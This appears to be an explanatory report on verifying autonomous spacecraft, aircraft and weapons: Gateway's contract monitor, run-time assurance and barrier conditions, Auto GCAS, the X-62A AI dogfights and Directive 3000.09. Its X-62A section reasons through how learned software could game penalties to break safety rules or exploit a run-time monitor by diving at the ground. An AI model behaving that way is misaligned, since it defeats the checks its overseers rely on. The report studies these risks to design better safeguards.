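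The team could not prove that the complete station would behave correctly. Until late in development, it had only rough versions of the module managers, so unexpected behaviour could still appear when the real ones were integrated. The team also considered checking every possible future from the station's current state during flight, but judged the computation impractical.

The team chose R2U2, a small monitor that compares live data with contracts, for use in flight. Kempa and colleagues describe a contract that allows exactly one task to use a shared resource whenever that resource is active. R2U2 reports "true" if one task is using the resource, "false" if two are, and "inactive" if the resource is off, because the contract's assumption then does not hold. A long record without a "false" is weak evidence if most of the results were "inactive".

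R2U2's developers proved its algorithms correct and compared the program's output with that of a simpler, slower program on more than 2,000 combinations of formulas and inputs. These checks give reason to trust the monitor, but they don't show that the contracts people give it are correct.

Timelines were too complicated for model checking because they could branch and run many tasks in parallel. A full simulation with the flight software ran only slightly faster than real time, so a 21-day timeline could take up to three weeks. In 2026, Dabney and colleagues presented a faster method that reduces a timeline to a list of events, varies their timing and outcomes at random, and uses R2U2 to check each run.

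Engineers can add rare cases to the random values, such as an unusually long task. By the 3/n bound, they need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 case at least once. Raising the case's probability makes it appear sooner, but the share of failed runs then no longer estimates how often the real timeline would fail.

The team also changed some behaviour without changing the flight software, because the schedule limited software updates. *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* (Ohi, Aaseng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built the response to a loss of contact with Earth from simpler actions, using data that the planner reads. This is practical, but such data need as much checking as code. On Perseverance, wrong heating information caused more lost activities than the planner's software did.

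None of this work has verified the station. *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023) reports only preliminary results, which it calls encouraging. *Formal Guarantees for Autonomous Operation of Human Spacecraft* (Badger, 2023) describes "plans" for formal analysis, and *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems* (Badger, 2026) still says that contracts "will be used" to verify the spacecraft.

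### What the human-rating rules require

NASA's human-rating rules, NPR 8705.2, set the requirements a spacecraft must meet before it may carry people. Prokop, Dorney and colleagues summarise the parts that shaped the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, in *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*. The vehicle must autonomously operate any function whose loss would be catastrophic, and it must isolate and recover from faults that would lead to catastrophe. In these rules, "autonomously" means without support from the ground, so an astronaut can help.

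The rules also require that the crew be able to override automatic control, except where switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

On a station with a crew, the two requirements fit together fairly well, because the software handles a fault and an astronaut who disagrees can take over. On an empty station, only controllers on Earth can override the software, and only while they have contact. During a 21-day gap in contact, nobody can override it, and it has to meet the autonomy requirement without the human help that the rules' definition allows.

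Overrides also weaken the proofs. An astronaut who turns on equipment by hand could push total demand above 24 kilowatts, and the guarantees of power and temperature would no longer apply. Engineers could make the software refuse the command, which would limit the crew's authority, or accept that the proof does not cover manual control. Allowing manual control seems better for most equipment, provided the software warns the crew about which guarantee they are about to lose.

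People have even less opportunity to override software during fast events. A failing rocket engine can destroy the vehicle before a person reacts, so the software has to decide whether to abort. The Space Launch System has more than 200 fault-management algorithms, covering over 1,600 failure scenarios. For each abort algorithm, engineers estimated how much it reduced the risk to the crew and compared this with the risk that a false alarm would end a good flight. People control the abort decision by setting the thresholds months before launch.

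SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket has a similar arrangement for destroying itself if it leaves its safe path. Its automatic system ran in shadow mode on 13 flights before taking over from human range-safety officers in February 2017. The system had to be 99.9 percent reliable, with 95 percent confidence. Even if all 13 flights were free of errors, they could support a claim of only about 79 percent reliability at that confidence level, since 0.79^13 ≈ 0.05. Showing 99.9 percent by flights alone would take about 3,000 error-free flights, so the case had to rest mainly on ground tests, analysis and redundant equipment.

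### HelioSwarm and fault responses from a model

Both Gateway and the Moon rocket needed responses to more faults than engineers could easily track by hand. In August 2026, NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* presented work that links fault management to model-based systems engineering, in which a project keeps its design in a connected model instead of separate documents. The work is for HelioSwarm, a planned group of nine spacecraft that will study turbulence in the solar wind.

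Such a model can show what a fault response has to achieve. Suppose it records which switch powers the heater that keeps a fuel line from freezing. Engineers can trace how a failure of that switch would affect the fuel line, work out how long the line would stay warm, and design a response that turns on a backup heater in time. If they later move the heater to another switch, the model shows which responses they need to change, whereas with separate documents someone has to remember to update each one.

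Tech Briefs describes a method for checking responses designed this way. Engineers model the fault-management logic as states and transitions, then simulate several faults at once. They also convert the model to Java and use Java PathFinder, the tool that reproduced the Remote Agent's deadlock, to look for combinations of faults that violate a stated property.

An error in the shared model can also make both the response and the check fail. If the model leaves out the connection between the heater and the fuel line, both will ignore the fuel line. Gateway had a comparable weakness, because its fault model depended on information from each module's builder. Engineers can find some of these omissions by causing faults in real hardware and comparing the results with the model's predictions.

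## The X-62A test jet and the Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons

The Remote Agent, Perseverance's planner and Gateway's software all followed rules that people had written. The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, has flown mock dogfights under the control of software that learned to fly in simulation. Engineers cannot yet prove that such software is safe, so the US Air Force keeps a pilot aboard and is developing ways to hold the software within fixed limits. The main technique, run-time assurance, already protects pilots in ordinary F-16s. It works well for dangers that engineers can measure, such as flying too close to the ground. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, also covers machines that choose targets, and the risk of choosing a wrong target is much harder to measure.

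### An untrusted controller and a trusted backup

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with four parts. The primary controller performs the task, and it can be a neural network, a conventional program or a human pilot. A monitor tracks the vehicle and the controller's commands. A backup controller has one or more ways to escape danger, and a switching rule determines which controller controls the vehicle.

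One common design repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the vehicle would be a moment later if it carried out the command.
3. The monitor simulates the backup's escape manoeuvre from that point.
4. If the escape would work, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over immediately, while it still has room to act.

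The vehicle starts in a state from which the backup can save it, and the monitor keeps it in such states. The backup can therefore always save the vehicle, whatever the primary controller proposes. Engineers can also replace the primary controller without repeating the safety proof.

The monitor has to look ahead because breaking a limit can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving toward a wall at 100 miles an hour from two feet away, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

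The switching rule also has to set when the primary controller regains control. If that happens as soon as the danger passes, the primary controller may steer straight back towards it, and the two controllers can alternate so quickly that they wear out the machinery. Many systems therefore keep the backup in control until another condition is met, such as a clear path ahead.

Run-time assurance adds hardware and software that can fail, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple, fully testable controller would do. They also say it does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. If the backup overrides the primary controller every few seconds, the system may be safe but will make little progress on its task.

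### The barrier condition

Switching to a backup can be abrupt, like a car that brakes hard whenever its driver gets slightly too close to something. Another type of run-time assurance adjusts the primary controller's commands gradually as the system nears danger.

Engineers first define a safety margin, h(x), where x is the state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed. The vehicle is safe as long as

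h(x) ≥ 0.

They then allow only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + a·h ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and a is a positive number that they choose. This is called the barrier condition, and it limits how fast the margin may shrink. If a is 0.5 per second, a margin of 100 may shrink by at most 50 a second, and a margin of 10 by at most 5 a second. At zero, it may not shrink at all. A margin that starts at h₀ is still at least h₀e^(−at) after t seconds, so it can approach zero but never go below it. Hobbs and colleagues use a more general condition, of which this is the simplest case.

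Take a car driving at v metres per second towards a wall d metres away, with brakes that can slow it by at most b metres per second every second. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a suitable margin is

h = 2bd − v².

If u is the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes, then dh/dt = −2v(b + u), and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ a·h/(2v) − b.

Let v = 20, b = 5 and a = 1. At 60 metres from the wall, h is 200 and u can be at most 0, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it is still travelling at 20 metres per second, it must brake at half strength or more at 50 metres and at full strength at 40 metres. At each moment, the system chooses the permitted command closest to the one the driver wanted, so it changes nothing when the car is far from the wall.

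A larger value of a lets the car get closer before the system intervenes, but the braking is then more sudden. Choosing the margin h is harder. The distance d alone would not work, because it leaves out the speed and therefore the room the car needs to stop. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough safe region the key challenge of this method. Finding one for a car and a wall takes one line of algebra, but for an aircraft with dozens of changing quantities it may be impractical, and engineers often go back to simulating an escape. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) applies the same ideas in orbit.

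### Pulling up at the last moment

In May 2016, a student pilot turning hard in an F-16 over Arizona passed out at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. Around the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over. It levelled the wings, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

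The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed Auto GCAS together, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). It entered service on F-16s in autumn 2014. Auto GCAS is run-time assurance with a person as the primary controller. Its monitor predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. On the F-16, the only escape manoeuvre is to roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5 g.

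A rough calculation shows how late the system can leave it. In a pull-up at n g, the wings produce n times the aircraft's weight. One part of that holds the aircraft up, and the other n − 1 parts bend its path upwards. For an aircraft diving at speed V and angle γ, the height lost is approximately

V²(1 − cos γ)/(g(n − 1)).

At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up loses

200² × (1 − 0.866)/(9.81 × 4) ≈ 137 metres.

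The aircraft is descending at 200 × sin 30° = 100 metres per second, so a half-second delay uses another 50 metres of height. The monitor must therefore act by about 187 metres above the ground. This figure includes no margin for map errors and assumes that the wings are already level and the full 5 g is available at once. Each second spent rolling would add 100 metres.

In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the pull-up and delay together use almost 600 metres. A fixed minimum height of 187 metres would therefore trigger the escape too late in the steeper dive, while one of 600 metres would interrupt many safe shallow dives. Simulating the escape avoids this problem because the height at which the system acts changes with the dive.

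### The cost of acting too early

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that takes the controls and pulls up too early during a planned attack run can ruin the run or create a new danger. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore required it to do no harm, not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order of priority. Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when it has to.

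To find out when an automatic recovery would be too early, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers measured timing as the number of seconds left before a recovery would just touch the ground. They used the pilots' choices to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time than that left, it does not interfere, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

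In the 30-degree dive above, the aircraft descends 150 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the system should act between 337 and 187 metres above the ground. If it acted five seconds before the 187-metre point, it would pull up at 687 metres and override every pilot who meant to recover at 500.

The pilot can switch Auto GCAS off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. Suppose that a cautious version would prevent 99 percent of crashes and a less cautious one 98 percent, but that annoyed pilots switch the cautious version off on one flight in ten. If crashes are equally likely on every flight, the cautious version prevents only

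0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89,

or 89 percent of them. (The numbers are invented.) Auto GCAS also has a setting with smaller safety buffers for low flying, which gives pilots a reason not to turn it off completely. A neural network would not switch off its monitor out of annoyance, but the engineers or commanders responsible for it might.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Neither page is dated, but the lower figures are probably older. Some F-16s have two seats, which would explain why more pilots than aircraft were saved.

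The laboratory also says that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75 percent of F-16 deaths, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74 percent of all F-16 deaths (0.75 × 0.98). The Air Force added it to the F-35 in 2019.

A dozen saves in real emergencies are strong evidence that Auto GCAS works when it is needed. To measure how often it fails, the Air Force would also need to count the crashes that the system should have prevented but did not, and the times it pulled up for no reason.

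### What still has to be trusted

Auto GCAS protects the pilot only if each of its own parts works:

| Part | What it consists of | An error that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and data | GPS and a digital terrain map | The map shows a ridge 50 metres too low |
| Aircraft model | A prediction of the pull-up | The aircraft can manage only 4 g |
| Monitor | Software that compares the path with the map | It checks points along the path and misses a peak between them |
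| Backup | The roll and pull-up | The aircraft is flying too slowly to pull up |

In the 30-degree dive, an aircraft that can pull only 4 g loses 182 metres in the pull-up instead of 137. If the system acted at 187 metres with half a second of delay, the aircraft would hit the ground. Engineers can allow for the worst aircraft performance they expect, but the system then acts earlier in every dive, even when the aircraft performs normally.

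Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?", since a second monitor would itself need checking. Designers instead try to make the monitor and backup simple enough to verify. The single escape manoeuvre makes verification easier, and it also helps pilots trust the system because they already know the manoeuvre from training. On larger projects, engineers can verify each part separately and combine the results using contracts like Gateway's.

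Sensors remain the weak point, as they were on DART. If the instruments wrongly showed that an upright F-16 was upside down, Auto GCAS could roll it over and pull it into the ground. The system therefore tests its inputs and does not take control if a system it depends on has failed. This is sensible when the primary controller is a trained pilot, who can usually fly well without it.

Switching off the safeguard when a sensor fails would be a much worse choice for a neural network, because the network itself might be receiving bad data at that moment. An aircraft with no pilot would need a further step, such as handing over to a simple autopilot that can fly it home using the sensors that still work. Hobbs and colleagues call this a reversionary controller, to distinguish it from a recovery controller, which returns control after the emergency.

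Monitors can also conflict with one another. For example, steering round a mountain may take an aircraft into forbidden airspace. One solution is to deal with the most serious danger first and accept the smaller violation. Another is to combine the monitors so that the system looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both the mountain and the airspace. The Air Force has taken the second approach in a system that combines ground and mid-air collision avoidance. Combining monitors can produce better manoeuvres but costs considerably more to develop and check.

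### Dogfights in 2022 and 2023

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme flew the X-62A with control software trained by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. The X-62A suits this work because engineers can load a new control program between flights. It can also imitate the handling of other aircraft.

Human pilots follow training rules in practice fights, such as a minimum height and a minimum distance from the other aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to get software trained with machine learning to follow such rules. One is to subtract points when it breaks them. But suppose a win is worth 1 point, flying too close raises the chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, and the penalty is 0.05 points. Breaking the rule gains 0.1 points on average and loses 0.05, so the software learns to break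 it. A larger penalty may make it fly too cautiously to fight well, and no penalty guarantees that it will follow the rule.

The other way is to enforce the rules with run-time assurance. This gives a guarantee, subject to the conditions above, but it complicates training. Software that learns with the monitor switched on may come to rely on it, for instance by diving at the ground because the monitor always pulls the aircraft up. Software that learns without the monitor may behave oddly when its commands stop having their usual effect. Hobbs and colleagues say researchers are still working out how best to combine training with run-time assurance.

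Soha's *X-62A VISTA điều khiển bằng AI*, a Vietnamese news report, says the X-62A made 12 flights in December 2022 and 21 in 2023. In the 2022 flights, the software carried out simulated air combat while staying within set airspace boundaries. In the 2023 flights, it flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of about 1,900 kilometres an hour.

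At that speed, aircraft heading straight for each other would cover 600 metres in

600/528 ≈ 1.1 seconds.

The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disconnect the software at any time. They were a good safeguard against strange software behavior when the other aircraft was far away. In a close head-on pass, though, a pilot would have only about a second to notice a bad turn, disconnect the software and steer away. Safety at those moments must have depended mainly on the planned separation, the software itself and any automatic limits on it.

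DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to disconnect the software during the dogfights, and that the software had complied with the norms of safe flying. It also reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. The Remote Agent's managers, by contrast, had refused to send up a patch for a known bug because the team had barely tested the patch.

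The difference is partly due to the X-62A landing after every flight, so engineers can examine it and try again. Run-time assurance can also help, because engineers can change the learned pilot without affecting a proof about the monitor. But changes to the monitor, or to the software that connects it to the aircraft, would affect that proof, and DARPA's total does not separate them from changes to the pilot.

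The changes also make it hard to use the flights as evidence of reliability. If the same software had flown all 21 flights without an intervention, that would still be consistent with an intervention rate of up to 13 percent of flights, since 0.87^21 ≈ 0.05. Because the software kept changing, that bound does not apply to any one version. The flights showed that learned software could fly a fighter close to another aircraft under supervision, but they give little indication of how often it would make a dangerous mistake.

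Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that in May 2024 the AI flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. The flight showed the Air Force's confidence in the software, but one more flight added almost nothing to the evidence for it.

### Real sensors and a monitor for AI pilots

The X-62A has since moved on from dogfights and used a real sensor to find its way to a target. Test aircraft often use simulated targets, or simulated readings of real ones, so that engineers can study one problem at a time. Real readings are noisy, incomplete and often ambiguous, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

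In April 2026, in a test series called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried a pod that tracks other aircraft by their heat. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights. The company announced the intercepts in August. By its account, the pod tracked the target and sent the results to the AI, which flew the X-62A. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань*, an October Ukrainian news report on the intercepts and plans for further tests, instead credits the AI with detecting the target.

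The 27 intercepts do not give a success rate without the number of attempts, but they show that the software could handle real data from this sensor and this kind of target. The target was flying as part of the test, whereas an enemy aircraft might release flares, hide in cloud or turn to attack.

A heat sensor also measures a target's direction much better than its distance. DART hit its target satellite after receiving accurate directions but wrong distances. A monitor meant to keep the X-62A away from the T-38 should therefore not rely on the pod alone. On a test range, the other aircraft can transmit its own position, giving the monitor an independent source. An enemy aircraft would not do this, so a monitor that works on the range could be less reliable in combat.

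The Air Force Test Pilot School ran a second series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, in April. According to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the school tried an AI pilot from an outside developer and "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within users' limits. A strong monitor is more valuable with outside software, because the Air Force may know little about how the developer trained and tested it.

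3Laws Robotics makes one such monitor, called Guardrails. Aerospace America reports that human pilots in the X-62A tried to leave a set area and break altitude and g limits, but Guardrails stopped them. This is a better test than ordinary flying because the pilots were looking for failures. In July 2025, 3Laws and the Test Pilot School began extending Guardrails to AI pilots. In the first phase, they connected it to an AI pilot in simulation, where it kept the aircraft safe even during unsafe manoeuvres.

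A program can reverse its commands far faster than a pilot can, so it may reveal timing errors that no pilot could, although in theory it should not matter which of them is giving the commands. A simulation can find some of these errors, but only if it reproduces the real aircraft's delays. It is unclear whether Guardrails supplied the safety rules in HAVE HOLIDAYS. If it did, the monitor had moved from simulation to flight within about nine months.

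The X-62A is also due to receive a radar, more computing power and better data links. InternetUA reports that the Air Force received more than 30 proposals for research flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, and had expected to pick three. After the upgrade, the X-62A is to work with VENOM, a group of F-16s that the Air Force is converting to test autonomy. Several aircraft flying the same software would accumulate flight hours much faster, and many more hours are needed as evidence about machine-learned pilots.

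### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and a new version in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, such as a missile that follows the aircraft a pilot has chosen as its target.

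The directive applies to both types, from design to use. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, or munitions that a person guides by hand. It probably does not cover the X-62A's test flights, because the aircraft practises reaching a target without firing at it. It could cover the same software on an armed drone, particularly if the drone also chose its targets.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The US government explained in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. Human judgment also need not mean manual control of the weapon.

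For example, a commander might send a drone to attack any air-defence radar it finds in an area 10 kilometres wide during the next hour. The commander has judged the place, the time and the type of target, but has not seen the radar the drone will hit. That judgement could be enough in an empty desert. Near a city, the drone might find a radar beside an apartment block, which the commander could not have taken into account when deciding an hour earlier. The directive leaves it to commanders, lawyers and reviewers to decide when such a judgement is enough.

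### Tests, reviews and waivers

The Pentagon must put autonomous weapons through verification, validation and realistic trials. The tests should show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Designers must also ensure that failures that could lead to unintended attacks are unlikely and would do limited harm.

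If a weapon changes after testing, whether through its developers' work or machine learning, testers must check that its safety features still work.

Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. They consider whether the design, tests, training and legal review are adequate.

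Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, as long as they do not pick new targets if they lose contact with their operator. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks are also exempt, provided they aim at equipment such as incoming missiles and not at people. Another exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar. Exempt weapons still have to go through the tests.

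The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. A waiver is understandable in a war, when a late weapon may be useless. But developers are also most likely to cut testing short when they are rushed, as the DART team did to keep its launch date, and a waiver skips review by the officials best placed to notice.

### Whether the rule has changed

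The 2023 version of the directive still seems to have been the basis of policy in July 2026, though other policies around it have changed. Tan (2026) argued that month in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update and that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, a separate document on how US forces decide what to attack. The text is unpublished, but Bloomberg saw it, and NDTV carries Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says a person currently starts each action. It foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines,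 but does not provide them.

A Pentagon official responded that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing the present, while the doctrine's new chapter is about the future, so the two do not strictly contradict each other. The directive would allow a weapon to operate with or without a person making those decisions if it passed its tests and reviews, so the official's assurance goes further than the written rule.

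Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also created a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, *Under new management*, July 2026). A single office could make testing more consistent across programmes, but it could also put more pressure on testers if the Pentagon judges the office mainly by how quickly it delivers weapons.

### Whether a system that learns can pass

A neural network that stops learning before its tests can satisfy the rule on changes the same way any other program does. Testers examine one version, and the weapon uses that version until they have checked the next. If a network keeps learning in service, the Pentagon would have to switch off learning between tests or show that nothing the network could learn would affect its safety features.

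Retesting takes time, and Lockheed Martin considers three months fast for integrating and ground-testing the AI pilots that flew in HAVE HEAT. At that rate, a weapon could receive about four software updates a year, while an enemy might change tactics in weeks. Commanders would then have to choose between outdated software and updates that nobody has tested properly.

The requirement to work against an adapting enemy is harder to meet. By the 3/n bound, supporting a claim that a weapon picks a wrong target in fewer than one attack in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials in a row without an error, but an enemy has an incentive to create conditions that the trials left out. Random tests may never include a paint pattern that makes the network mistake a bus for a missile launcher, while an enemy who discovers the pattern can use it every time.

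Critics doubt that any amount of testing can justify letting an autonomous weapon choose its targets. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control, which is a stricter standard than the appropriate human judgment the Pentagon requires. The group is concerned about error rates, but it also argues that even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers, it would be unclear who was responsible for the mistakes it did make.

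Defenders can reply that the directive requires adequate evidence, not proof, and that no weapon has ever been perfectly predictable. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who helped lead the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, has long argued that armed forces have their own reasons to avoid unreliable weapons. His argument is fair for weapons that fail often or endanger their own side, but it is less reassuring about rare mistakes that harm only civilians, which commanders have less military reason to find.

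Run-time assurance can meet some of the directive's requirements even if the primary controller is a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues see it as a way to use controllers that traditional methods cannot verify. Engineers can write a barrier condition for the edge of a permitted area, or have a monitor end the attack when time runs out. A weapon's backup can also often be simply to hold fire, though that may be the most dangerous choice for a ship under missile attack.

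The method does not extend to the choice of target, because no sensor reading falls steadily towards zero as an ambulance starts to look more like a troop carrier. A monitor would need its own software to recognise ambulances, probably another neural network. If both networks learned from similar pictures, the same image could cause errors in both, just as bad navigation data caused errors in both the guidance and collision-avoidance systems on DART.

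A fixed version of a learned pilot, held within monitored limits, could therefore probably meet the directive's safety tests for flying. The case for learned target selection is much weaker outside narrow settings. Over open sea, a weapon that fires only at objects approaching a ship at missile speed can check their speed and direction with radar, and few civilian objects would match. A weapon selecting targets in a crowded city would have to rely on the network's classification of objects, which has no comparable independent check.

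## Neural networks at the controls in orbit

In 2025, three research teams tested neural networks on machines in orbit. Two used Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. The third used a satellite weighing 4.2 kilograms. All three networks were small and had been trained in simulations on the ground, but they had very different amounts of authority. Stanford University's network only suggested routes. The Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) network set the forces that moved the robot, and the University of Würzburg's set those that turned the satellite. In a separate test, JPL used software to determine whether a satellite should take a picture.

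| Team | What the learned software decides | What can overrule it | Likely cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPL | Whether to take a picture | No person, in the time available | A lost picture |
| Stanford | A first guess at a route | An optimiser that reworks the guess before the robot moves | Extra computing time |
| NRL | The force and torque on Astrobee | A switch to the ordinary controller | A failed manoeuvre or a bump |
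| Würzburg | The torque from the satellite's wheels | Limits on the wheels, and a monitor that turns the network off | A satellite that spins too fast |

### A first guess that other software corrects

The optimiser in the Stanford experiment looks for a path that takes little effort from the fans and stays within limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles. Rotation and obstacles make this problem hard to solve directly, so the optimiser starts with a guess, solves a simpler problem that is accurate near that guess, and uses the answer as its next guess. The first guess is normally a straight line, but Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) used a neural network to supply it in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*.

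Calculating a square root by repeated guessing shows why this takes little trust. To find the square root of 2, take any guess x and replace it with

(x + 2/x)/2.

This reaches 1.4142 in two steps from 1.5 and in nine from 100. Anyone can check the answer by squaring it, without knowing where the guess came from. Starting from −1 leads to −1.4142, which also gives 2 when squared. The guess affects how long the search takes and which valid answer it finds, but a bad guess can't make a wrong answer pass the check.

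To train the network, the Stanford team ran the optimiser on about 13,000 random problems, most of them in a simulation of the station's Japanese module. The network learned to predict the optimiser's solutions. The team then tested it at NASA's Ames Research Center, where a copy of Astrobee floats on a cushion of air over a granite table. On 13 February 2025, Astrobee flew 18 trajectories on the station in a four-hour session. The team ran each problem with and without the network's guess, with these average results:

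| Type of movement | Starting from a straight line | Starting from the network's guess |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 2,096 iterations, 8.3 s | 2,357 iterations, 8.9 s |
| With rotation | 634 iterations, 2.6 s | 254 iterations, 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 iterations, 14.3 s | 2,106 iterations, 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 iterations, 11.2 s | 3,065 iterations, 12.7 s |

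The network cut the number of iterations by 60 percent for movements with rotation and by 50 percent for familiar obstacles. It gave no benefit in the other two cases. With unfamiliar obstacles, most of its guesses were infeasible, such as a path straight through the obstacle, and the optimiser had to repair them. This is the best evidence for the design, because a dangerous suggestion cost only about a second and a half of computing. (The obstacles were virtual, so Astrobee could not have hit them anyway.)

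Banerjee and colleagues' figures don't quite support their claim that both starting points led to the same final trajectory. The paths that began with the network's guess scored about 32 percent better on the optimiser's measure of effort when the obstacles were familiar, and about 12 percent worse when they were unfamiliar. The optimiser probably found different valid paths, much as the square root method can find either root.

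The optimiser itself still has to be trustworthy. It treats the safety limits as penalties and increases those penalties until any violations are small enough. This takes time, so the team had to adjust the number of iterations to finish planning within the time Astrobee's software allowed. Other software must therefore ensure the robot never flies a half-finished route. The limits also depend on an accurate estimate of Astrobee's position. The robot navigates by recognising features on the station's walls, and its position estimate drifted in areas with few features, even when the planned path was good. The team chose areas with more features and prepared to abort and steer the robot from the ground.

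### A network that sets the forces

NRL gave its network much more authority. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing Astrobee's ordinary controller with a network that takes the robot's speed and its distance from the goal as input and outputs a force and a torque. No optimiser checks those commands before the fans act on them.

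*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network trained in 10,000 simulated environments at once, with rewards for approaching the goal and penalties for moving fast. A version trained on random goals from the start reached fewer than 10 percent of them in later tests. The team then used a 22-level curriculum that began with a fixed goal about half a metre away and gradually added variation in the goal's position and the robot's orientation and mass. The resulting network succeeded about 92 percent of the time in the simulator.

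That is a modest score, because success only meant finishing within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of the goal. If each of eight manoeuvres independently had a 92 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.92^8 ≈ 0.49.

This may be too pessimistic, because most manoeuvres in orbit were simpler than the random ones in the simulator, but the team had good reason to expect a failure.

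The flight took place on 27 May 2025 and lasted about seven minutes. Astrobee undocked, made two 20-degree turns, moved half a metre and tried to dock, but failed. Its error detection found that the robot was too far from its intended position and switched to the ordinary controller, which held it in place. A human operator started a second attempt, and Astrobee docked while out of contact with the ground.

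The network was less accurate than the ordinary controller. On the granite table it drifted sideways and rotated more than it should have, and in orbit its undocking manoeuvre stopped short of the half-metre target, but within tolerance. For the flight, Chapin and colleagues compare the network's real performance with an ideal simulated run of the ordinary controller. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, but the ordinary controller also did better when both ran in the same simulator.

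NRL's main reason for using a network is that engineers could prepare new behaviour faster. On a planned satellite-repair spacecraft with robotic arms, generating and checking a single movement takes a skilled operator hours to days. NRL says training a network for a new task could take minutes to hours. But it also says engineers cannot yet verify such networks as rigorously as traditional controllers. Unless that changes, testing could take up much of the time saved on design.

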